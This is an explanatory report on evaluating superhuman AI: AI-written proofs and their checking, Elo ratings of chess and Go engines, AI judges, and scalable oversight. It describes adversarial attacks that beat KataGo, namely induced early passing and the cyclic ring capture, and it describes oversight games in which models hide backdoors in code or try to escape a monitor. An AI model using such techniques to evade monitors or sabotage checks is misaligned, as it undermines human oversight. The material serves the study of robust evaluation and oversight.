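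On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. OpenAI released a written proof and a formal one in Lean. According to Gamburd, about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and the manuscript is 166 pages long.

Gamburd gives 616,000 lines of Lean code, while Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives about 230,000. Some of the difference may be because the same repository also holds a formal proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

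Clay's official description of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would solve it. According to *The Positive Defect Problem*, OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, (C) and (D), which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Liu therefore stresses that OpenAI did not solve the unforced problem. Lean cannot determine which version matters, because it only checks a proof against the statement as written.

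Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports a dispute over credit in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about his work, and an OpenAI researcher called his allegations "false and inflammatory".

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians thought the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was not written for humans, though it could help the field after serious rewriting.

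Soon after the announcement, Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages. The mathematicians' confidence presumably came mostly from the Lean proof. Using AI doesn't by itself make a proof this hard to explain. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also used machine assistance and Lean in their related work, and Gamburd notes that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

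### Where the Lean proof and the written proof differ

In October, Bastounis and colleagues argued that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The mismatches they describe are in intermediate steps, although Liu characterizes the dispute as one over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but that it cannot be used to verify the 166-page written proof. They explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof contains a mistake.

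One mismatch concerns an operator N, which measures how a function changes along a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface. The proof has to undo this operation on a function F and control the result and its first m derivatives. The paper claims that this requires m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and the more derivatives of F they bound, the smaller the high-frequency waves must be. Undoing N multiplies the size of each wave by at most about its frequency. Wave k then contributes at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³ with m + 4 derivatives, or 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ with m + 5.

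In two dimensions, such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so both arguments work, and the Lean version requires more than necessary. The paper's estimate therefore looks sound to me. The theorem doesn't depend on that estimate, since Lean accepted a proof that uses the weaker one.

The other mismatch, which is harder to dismiss, concerns the effect of pressure near the edge of a region of size R. The paper bounds this effect using one quantity, B. The Lean bound also uses a second quantity, A, and comes from a substantively different argument. The paper relates A to B, but Bastounis and colleagues explain that this relation isn't enough to recover the paper's bound from Lean's. A mathematician who used the paper's bound would be relying on an argument that Lean has not verified.

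AI may help with this kind of comparison too. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma containing the first mismatch, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They had told it where to look, so this doesn't show that it could compare the whole paper with the code.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous, translating it faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem that no program can always solve. This result is about translating every possible text, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate faithfully.

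The theorem is widely accepted informally but has no official verdict. According to Gamburd, the Clay Institute said within a week of the announcement that it was contemplating the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it considers a prize. Bastounis and colleagues want the written proof to go through the same peer review as any other. This seems right, because later researchers will want to use the proof's lemmas as well as its conclusion.

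### The release of 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Liu reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results and list no human authors. The claims include a major result about Kakeya sets in four dimensions and a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Liu thinks many of the results would be publishable in top journals if correct.

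About half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but they include only manuscripts in which somebody had found a problem by then. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read them all.

Liu and colleagues built an AI system called OSVerify to do some of this work. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and lists possible errors. A second agent examines each one separately and decides whether it is a substantial error, a minor one or not an error. The design relies on the finding that models can often recognise an error once they are shown where it is, even if they could not find it themselves.

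Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints claiming progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

All eleven preprints fail if any nontrivial mistake makes a proof wrong, but they all pass if a proof counts as right when its authors can repair it, so a grader should choose the standard according to what the grade is for. Neither result is much evidence about the other manuscripts, because the eleven were not a random sample and their claimed results were unusually important. Liu also has an interest in OSVerify's success, though the experts' confirmation makes the claim more credible.

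The developers tested OSVerify on proofs whose correctness people had already judged. They used a weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for a model to handle reliably. The table shows the share of incorrect proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
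| One AI judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 AI judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify did much better than voting, but even its best version accepted more than a third of the incorrect proofs of research problems. These figures are rough because the test set contained only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit on false rejections allowed one.

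Stronger models can also miss errors repeatedly. Liu and two co-authors used AI to write a proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. Leading OpenAI and Anthropic models found no error in an early draft over twelve rounds of checks, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places.

### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI systems on mathematical problems, with experts refereeing every answer. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never posted online. The informal first batch had ten problems. Liu reports that experts judged about five solutions by an internal OpenAI model to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia.

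*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes the second batch, a formal benchmark with ten new problems. The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses (programs that organise a model's work on a task). Each system received the problems once and returned its solutions without further help. The organisers later published the solutions, costs and referee reports.

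Experts judged the solutions on both correctness and exposition. Terence Tao reports in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The figure of seven out of ten is based on the best of four attempts, so somebody had to work out which attempts were good. OSVerify's test set gives an idea of how much sorting that takes: 59 of its 94 solutions to problems from the two batches are wrong.

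The referees also had the advantage that each problem's contributor already knew a solution, which would not be the case for an unsolved problem. First Proof is therefore good evidence that experts can grade AI proofs of research-level results, but weaker evidence that they could do so if the AI were much more capable than they are.

*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics and objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof. The directors were unpaid, but some of the money went to research grants for the referees. This is a real conflict of interest, although others can check the published referee reports for bias.

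Acuaviva and Acuaviva used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and coding agents on open problems in Banach space theory. They chose their own field because the person checking a proof has to know the definitions, the cited results and the literature of the area. They published five new results after verifying and editing the proofs themselves, and the material on one problem takes up about 50 pages. Two people cannot do this for 722 results.

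### Whether human referees can be removed

Tao argues that mathematics is moving from proof scarcity to "proof abundance". He divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and eventually making it part of the field's standard theory. AI speeds up the first stage most, so work piles up at the later ones. Even if AI also verified every proof and explained it well, the papers would still overwhelm volunteer referees, and more would be published than the field could absorb.

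Tao notes that websites such as the Erdős problems database, which collects open questions, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to check it themselves. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, reports that automated submissions have led several journals to stop evaluating new manuscripts.

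Polished writing can make a referee's work harder. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows where the author struggled, and so where the referee should check most closely. Tao warns that AI-written proofs can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

He would accept AI filters that screen out papers with poor verification or missing attribution, but he does not believe journals can do without human referees. His main reason is that a community's acceptance is a slow human process that authors and their tools cannot optimise by themselves. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if it has passed a proof checker.

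In a 2018 talk that Lehalle quotes, the mathematician André Joyal said that if a proof assistant had verified a paper, its referee would only have to decide whether the result was interesting. Joyal thought this would be better in many ways. Lehalle adds that the effort needed to produce a correct proof is falling toward zero, while a shared understanding of why a result matters and how others could extend it remains scarce. He still wants peer review, because authors and referees mostly discuss the choice of problem and approach.

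Tao accepts that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence, so he and Joyal disagree more about what a referee is for than about what Lean can establish. Joyal's proposal seems reasonable to me when a theorem is short and uses standard definitions. It wouldn't work for an unverified manuscript, or for a paper whose lemmas differ from the formal ones.

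Much can remain unsettled after somebody produces Lean code, as recent announcements show. Liu describes four large claims from 2026, including an answer to a 1947 question about whether the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure.

| Claim | Written account | Lean code | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex structure on the six-sphere (August) | 108 pages and a separate exposition | Yes | Experts find it plausible and are still checking |
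| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force (September) | 166 pages | About 230,000 or 616,000 lines | Mathematicians think it correct, but the Lean and written proofs differ |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | A short note | Reportedly 17 million lines | Newly announced |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force (November) | A written proof | About 600,000 lines | Nobody has checked it independently, and the numerical part is unreleased |

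The Riemann hypothesis would suit Joyal's proposal very well. Its statement takes only a few lines, so mathematicians could confirm that Lean had checked the right theorem without reading 17 million lines of proof. They would then know that the hypothesis was true but might have little idea why. The unforced Navier–Stokes claim suits the proposal less well, because nobody can check the complete argument until the numerical part is released.

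Some AI results need much less machinery to check. In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It is an explicit formula, and Weinreich notes that people can easily verify it by hand, although it is much harder to see where it came from. People can also work through longer arguments when they think the effort is worthwhile. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument.

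Weinreich doubts that enough mathematicians would do this for thousands of papers. Journals already struggle to find a single referee even for very good work, and he thinks checking a flood of AI-generated papers sounds boring. He expects companies to offer AI referees as the solution.

Gamburd expects the proofs to become unreadable. Developers can train a model on a proof checker's verdict at almost no cost, and that verdict doesn't depend on whether the proof is clear. They could also reward clear explanations, but the people or AI systems judging them would have to follow the mathematics.

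## Rating chess and Go programs stronger than any human

To rank chess and Go programs that are stronger than any human, evaluators have them play one another and convert the results into ratings. These ratings predict games between similar programs well, but they are much weaker evidence of how far the programs exceed humans or how badly they can fail.

### The Elo model

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed his rating system for the United States Chess Federation. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

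E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The rating formula predicts that players with equal ratings will each score 50%, and that a player rated 200 points above an opponent will score about 76%. Players gain points when they score more than predicted and lose points when they score less.

Elo's formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength. A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The formula follows if a player with rating R has a strength of 10^(R/400), so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten.

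Solving for the gap gives

d = 400 log₁₀[E/(1 − E)]

A 90% score means odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 0.954, so the gap is about 382 points. A 99% score means odds of 99 to 1 and a gap of about 798 points. Over n games without draws, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 174/√[nE(1 − E)].

| Expected score | Gap | Standard error after 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 35 |
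| 90% | 382 | 58 |
| 99% | 798 | 175 |

When the stronger player has a 99% chance of winning each game, the rating gap estimated from a 100-game match depends on one or two games. If the weaker player wins two games instead of one, the estimate falls from 798 to 676 points. The weaker player also has a 37% chance of winning none, in which case the formula gives an infinite gap. Measuring a 798-point gap as precisely as a gap of zero takes about 25 times as many games.

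Even a perfect record can be weak evidence of how much stronger a program is than its human opponents. ELF OpenGo, a Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that this establishes only a win rate of at least 83% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a gap of about 277 Elo points.

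### How humans left the comparison pool

Ratings can place humans and programs on one scale only if the two groups play each other. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports the results below for the best-known chess matches between them. The last column applies Elo's formula to each score.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score | Program's implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 6 | −120 |
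| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 | 58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 0 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 4 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | 417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 120 |

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 implies a rating lead of only 58 points, with a margin of error several times as large. Human champions were still drawing matches against programs in 2003. They stopped playing serious matches against engines on equal terms after Kramnik's defeat in 2006, and by 2009 a program for pocket devices could score 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament. Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers in 40 years, with a dozen at most for any major version of a program. The United States Chess Federation calls a rating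 "provisional" if it is based on 25 games or fewer.

Go programs overtook the best human players in little more than a year. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, a stronger version called Master won 60 online games against professionals without a loss, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. If the professionals Master played were all as strong as each other, its 60 straight wins would rule out a rating gap smaller than about 480 points but would set no upper limit on the gap.

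A match in July 2026 briefly reconnected the two groups. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Shin had said beforehand that nobody could beat AI in an even game (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). Even with the handicap, he had put his chance of winning at about 10% (Chosun Online, *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転*, 2026). Some analysts had suggested that humans might need six stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

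Experts evidently had only a rough idea of the gap, and three games are too few to determine it. Shin had studied KataGo for months and still wasn't confident that he could beat it consistently with two stones. A stone is also worth more to strong players than to weak ones, so stones can't be converted to Elo points at a fixed rate.

### How testers rate engines

Independent testers now rate chess programs, or engines, by playing them against each other. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* traces the oldest established rating list, SSDF, to the dedicated chess computers of the 1980s. Two other major lists, CCRL and CEGT, date from 2005.

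CCRL (2026) based its May 2026 rating list for fast chess on 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs. Each program gets the equivalent of two minutes plus one second per move on a particular Intel processor and may not compute during its opponent's turn. The testers supply general openings of up to 12 moves and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. Rating software called Bayeselo then finds the ratings that best fit all the results. Stockfish 17.1 came first with 3792, give or take 10 points.

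When Regan wrote, the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Stockfish's rating of 3792 was 910 points higher, but this gap means very little because CCRL's list contains no games against humans. Elo's formula uses only differences between ratings, so if CCRL added 500 points to every engine's rating, all the predicted results would stay the same. No number of games between engines can therefore determine whether Stockfish belongs at 3292, 3792 or 4292 on the human scale, and the testers have to choose the level by convention.

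The rating gaps between engines also depend on the rating method. In January 2024, CCRL changed a setting so that the rating program Bayeselo would estimate White's advantage and the frequency of draws from the games instead of using default values. In the forum thread *CCRL rating list*, users discussed an apparent drop of 120 points, though the engines had not changed. One engine developer, looking at a small sample, thought that weaker engines had lost more points, while Stockfish had gained about 50.

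Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several engines, writes in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that CCRL and CEGT give roughly the same ratings to engines near 3500, but that CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributes this gap to the different rating programs. In another thread, *CCRL question re bayeselo*, he explains that Bayeselo's single setting for draws is unrealistic across such a wide range of strength, so testers have to choose which part of the range to rate accurately.

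Computer Chess Index (2026) has tried to relate the ratings on its engine list to those on Lichess, a website where people and bots play. It entered bots there and found that dividing an engine's rating by 1.82 and adding 987 roughly predicted its Lichess rating. A 100-point lead on the engine list would therefore correspond to about 55 points on Lichess. The project warns that the two scales are still not directly comparable.

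Wang and colleagues used a longer chain of comparisons to estimate KataGo's strength on the human scale. Based on ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record, they assumed it would beat the world's best player, rated 3845, at least 90% of the time, which implied a rating of 4245 or higher. They added 150 points for a later version of ELF OpenGo, treated an early KataGo as equal to that version, and used games between KataGo networks to rate a newer network. They estimated that this network, playing without search, had a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional.

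Results from an online Go server roughly support that estimate. But if ELF OpenGo's true lead over the best human were 280 points instead of 400, every later rating in the chain would be 120 points too high.

### What distorts the ratings

Draws hide differences between very strong players. Regan considers an engine that can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If it draws half and loses the rest, it scores 25%, so a perfect opponent can be rated at most 191 points higher. If it draws 90%, the limit is 35 points.

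Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from openings that favour one side and having each engine play both sides. Suppose engine A wins 4% of its games against B from balanced openings and draws the rest, which implies a rating gap of 14 points. From unbalanced openings, A wins 60% of its games with the favoured side, B wins 40% with that side, and all the other games are draws. A now scores 55%, which implies a gap of 35 points. The unbalanced openings make the gap easier to detect, but they also change its size.

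Games between versions of the same program can exaggerate progress. Ken Thompson matched versions of his chess machine Belle that searched to different depths and found a gain of about 200 rating points for each extra half-move. He and Joe Condon later found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. In 1990, Hans Berliner and colleagues warned that forecasts of this kind had "time and again" overestimated the real gains. A likely reason is that a deeper search finds exactly the mistakes that a shallower version of the same program makes, whereas other opponents make different mistakes.

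Forecasts could be too low or too high. Berliner's group concluded that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, while the developers of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two predictions.

An engine's rating also depends on its computing resources. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network that rates about 2738 without search reaches 4500 when it examines 512 positions per move. But better software can outweigh faster hardware. Regan describes an experiment in which a modern engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times faster.

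Elo's formula treats strength as a single number, so it cannot represent cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, the best fit gives them the same rating, which gives each a 50% chance in every game. If A then plays B more often and C less often, A's rating rises even though none of them has improved.

### Engines as judges of human moves

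Engines have become strong enough to grade human players. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to judge the moves in every world championship match. Regan's method uses another engine, Rybka 3, to evaluate nearly every legal move in each position. He calibrated the method on thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700, so it can estimate the rating that usually goes with a player's choices.

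The method gives information about every move instead of one result per game. For the 1997 match, it rates Kasparov's play at 2585 and Deep Blue's at 2850. The margins of error are still wide (260 and 190 points) because there were only about 205 moves per side.

Regan acknowledges that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stops distinguishing players' strength somewhere below 3100. Results from the World Computer Chess Championship are consistent with this. In 2013, the engine Junior scored 7.5 out of 10, but its moves were rated 2995, compared with 3095 for the next four engines. In 2015, Jonny scored 7 out of 8 but was also rated lower than the next four. These differences are within the margins of error and could be due to chance, but an engine used to judge stronger engines has the same problem as the grandmasters in Manheim's example.

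### Weak opponents that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found a cycle involving KataGo. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary. The new one sets up a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

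The adversary used this cyclic attack to win 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo far stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Elo's formula, applied only to the 1,000 games, would rate the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. Yet the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

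People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls Pelrine a strong amateur. Without computer help during play, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

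KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against them.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
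| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the 65% win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. But every defended program remained vulnerable to at least one new attack, and a human expert could reproduce several of these attacks.

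KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. KataGo learns mainly by playing itself, and ring-shaped groups are too rare in those games for it to learn how they work. These groups also come in a huge number of variations, and training on some of them doesn't teach the program to handle the rest.

KataGo's rating was accurate for the opponents it normally met, but because it averaged over those opponents, it could not rule out that a strategy almost nobody used would beat KataGo. Average strength is therefore a poor measure of whether a system will withstand someone who wants it to fail, though it is reasonable for choosing a training partner. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. The attackers could practise against a copy that could not learn from its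 defeats, but many deployed AI systems are just as easy to practise against.

### Head-to-head ratings of language models

Three features of chess and Go make ratings possible without a stronger judge. The rules are fixed, so every player faces the same task. The final position determines the result, so nobody has to assess the moves. And programs can easily play thousands of games.

Chatbot Arena applies the same mathematics to language models. Users see two anonymous replies to a prompt and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Users vote for free, so collecting many comparisons costs little. The rules are less fixed than in chess or Go because users choose the prompts, so a model's rating depends on what they ask. The larger difference is that a person, rather than the rules, has to decide the winner.

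Suppose model A gives the better answer in 90% of comparisons, which is a true gap of 382 Elo points. If a judge recognises the better answer with probability q, A's share of the votes is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

| Judge picks the better answer | A's share of votes | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 90% | 82% | 263 |
| 75% | 70% | 147 |
| 60% | 58% | 56 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | −56 |

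If a judge is right 75% of the time, even a model that always gave the better answer would lead by only 191 points. As with extra test questions, more votes don't remove this error. The result in the last row is possible when the worse answer is more convincing, as it often was for the graders in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Like engine lists, these ratings cannot show how a model compares with people unless the pool includes people's answers. OpenAI's GDPval included answers from professionals. Ignoring ties, GPT-5's 39% win rate against them corresponds to a rating about 78 points below theirs.

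Manheim's claim that ranking systems against each other fails outside competitive domains is too broad, because a mechanical check can sometimes decide the winner. Two models could race to prove a theorem in Lean, or one could defend a computer system while the other tried to break in. A rating from such contests would be as trustworthy as the check that decides them, but it would cover only tasks that have such a check.

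Scoring a game by its rules also exposes blind spots that a judge might share. When KataGo lost its ring of stones, the final score revealed the mistake, however high KataGo had estimated its chance of winning. If a language model and its judges share a comparable weakness, the judges can keep voting for its wrong answers, and its rating will stay high.

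## AI systems as graders of stronger AI systems

Evaluators often use a language model to grade answers when no rule can determine whether an answer is good and experts are too scarce or expensive. An AI judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Whether it can replace trusted human labels depends on how its mistakes compare with those of the system it grades.

### How a language model grades

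*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a language-model judge as a function that takes something to be judged and some context, and returns a verdict. If the context includes an answer key, the judge only has to decide whether the system's answer means the same as the key's. If it includes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, often without a reference, so its own knowledge matters more.

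Some verdicts by AI judges are close to chance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test in which the judge's probability of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of answer pairs, so asking again about one of those pairs could easily produce a different winner.

Evaluators can calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of answers. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) summarise the judge's accuracy with Youden's index, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. They advise measuring it again after any change to the product, its users, the guidelines, or the judge's prompt or model. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators instead treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough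 fixes, such as combining several prompts.

### At best, half the trusted labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many trusted labels an AI judge can save. Their starting point is a standard way of combining the two kinds of evidence:

estimated accuracy = average judge verdict + average of (trusted label − judge verdict)

The first average covers a large set of answers that only the judge has marked. The second covers a small sample with trusted labels and removes the judge's bias. An evaluator can also give the judge's verdicts less weight when they are poor.

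Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method beats this one with the best weighting. They also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system, even unlimited verdicts can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it.
- The evaluator draws answers independently at random and doesn't select them for labelling based on the judge's verdicts.
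- The method gives the right accuracy on average, whatever errors the judge makes, and does not model which questions are hard.
- The judge's verdicts match the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

The last assumption limits how reliable a rejection can be. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of them. Both totals include the right answers the judge accepts. The rest of the judge's correct verdicts are wrong answers it rejects, and the rest of the system's right answers are ones the judge rejects. The judge must therefore reject as many right answers as wrong ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. If the judge were less accurate, a rejected answer would be more likely right than wrong.

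The best such judge accepts 800 answers, all of them right, and rejects 200, half of which are right. Without the judge's verdict, a trusted label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the verdict, the variance is zero for accepted answers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the rejected fifth. The average remaining variance is 0.05, so each trusted label used with the judge is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without it.

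The table compares this judge with three others that also give the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000 answers. The last column assumes unlimited verdicts.

| Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Value of each trusted label | Labels needed to match 500 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.80 | 278 |
| 90 | 90 | 1.64 | 305 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 | 401 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 500 |

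The judge in the last row is useless because it accepts everything, although 90% of its verdicts are correct. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. In general, each trusted label used with a judge is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without one, where ρ is the correlation between trusted labels and the judge's verdicts. The theorem shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half under these assumptions.

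A more accurate judge can save more trusted labels. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system it grades, each trusted label used with the judge can replace up to 2/ε trusted labels used alone. Cutting the number of trusted labels by 90% would therefore require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system.

In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that using an AI judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. The reduction was larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but it stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the system it graded.

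The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, because the judge can then be right more often than the system. The *Hard2Verify* results suggest that this sometimes happens in mathematics. Evaluators can also sample easy and hard questions separately, but when Dorner and colleagues did this for leading models, they rarely got past a factor of two. The theorem applies equally to cheap human graders, so replacing an AI judge with a crowd of non-experts wouldn't avoid the limit.

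Ranking systems without trusted labels is much riskier. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions the judge gets wrong. Each extra right answer counts as a disagreement with the judge, so ranking the systems by agreement puts them in exactly the reverse order. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the MMLU benchmark, got the order of the ten best models badly wrong. Without further assumptions, a judge whose verdicts are 85% correct is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their accuracies differ by more than 30 percentage points.

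Like the random audits described earlier, the method works only if the trusted labels are correct.

### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how a weaker model's chance of catching a stronger one falls as the capability gap grows. It used four games between an overseer (the Guard) and a model trying to defeat it (the Houdini).

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and the Guard decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that must still pass its original tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, a fictional AI system tries to escape the company that built it while a monitor tries to stop it.

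Engels and colleagues played many models against one another as both Guard and Houdini, and used the results to give each model an Elo rating for each role in each game. They fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. A model whose general rating is 400 points higher than another's should win about 91% of their ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons.

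They used the lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Adding steps narrows the gap between models and makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. For each game, the estimates below use the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

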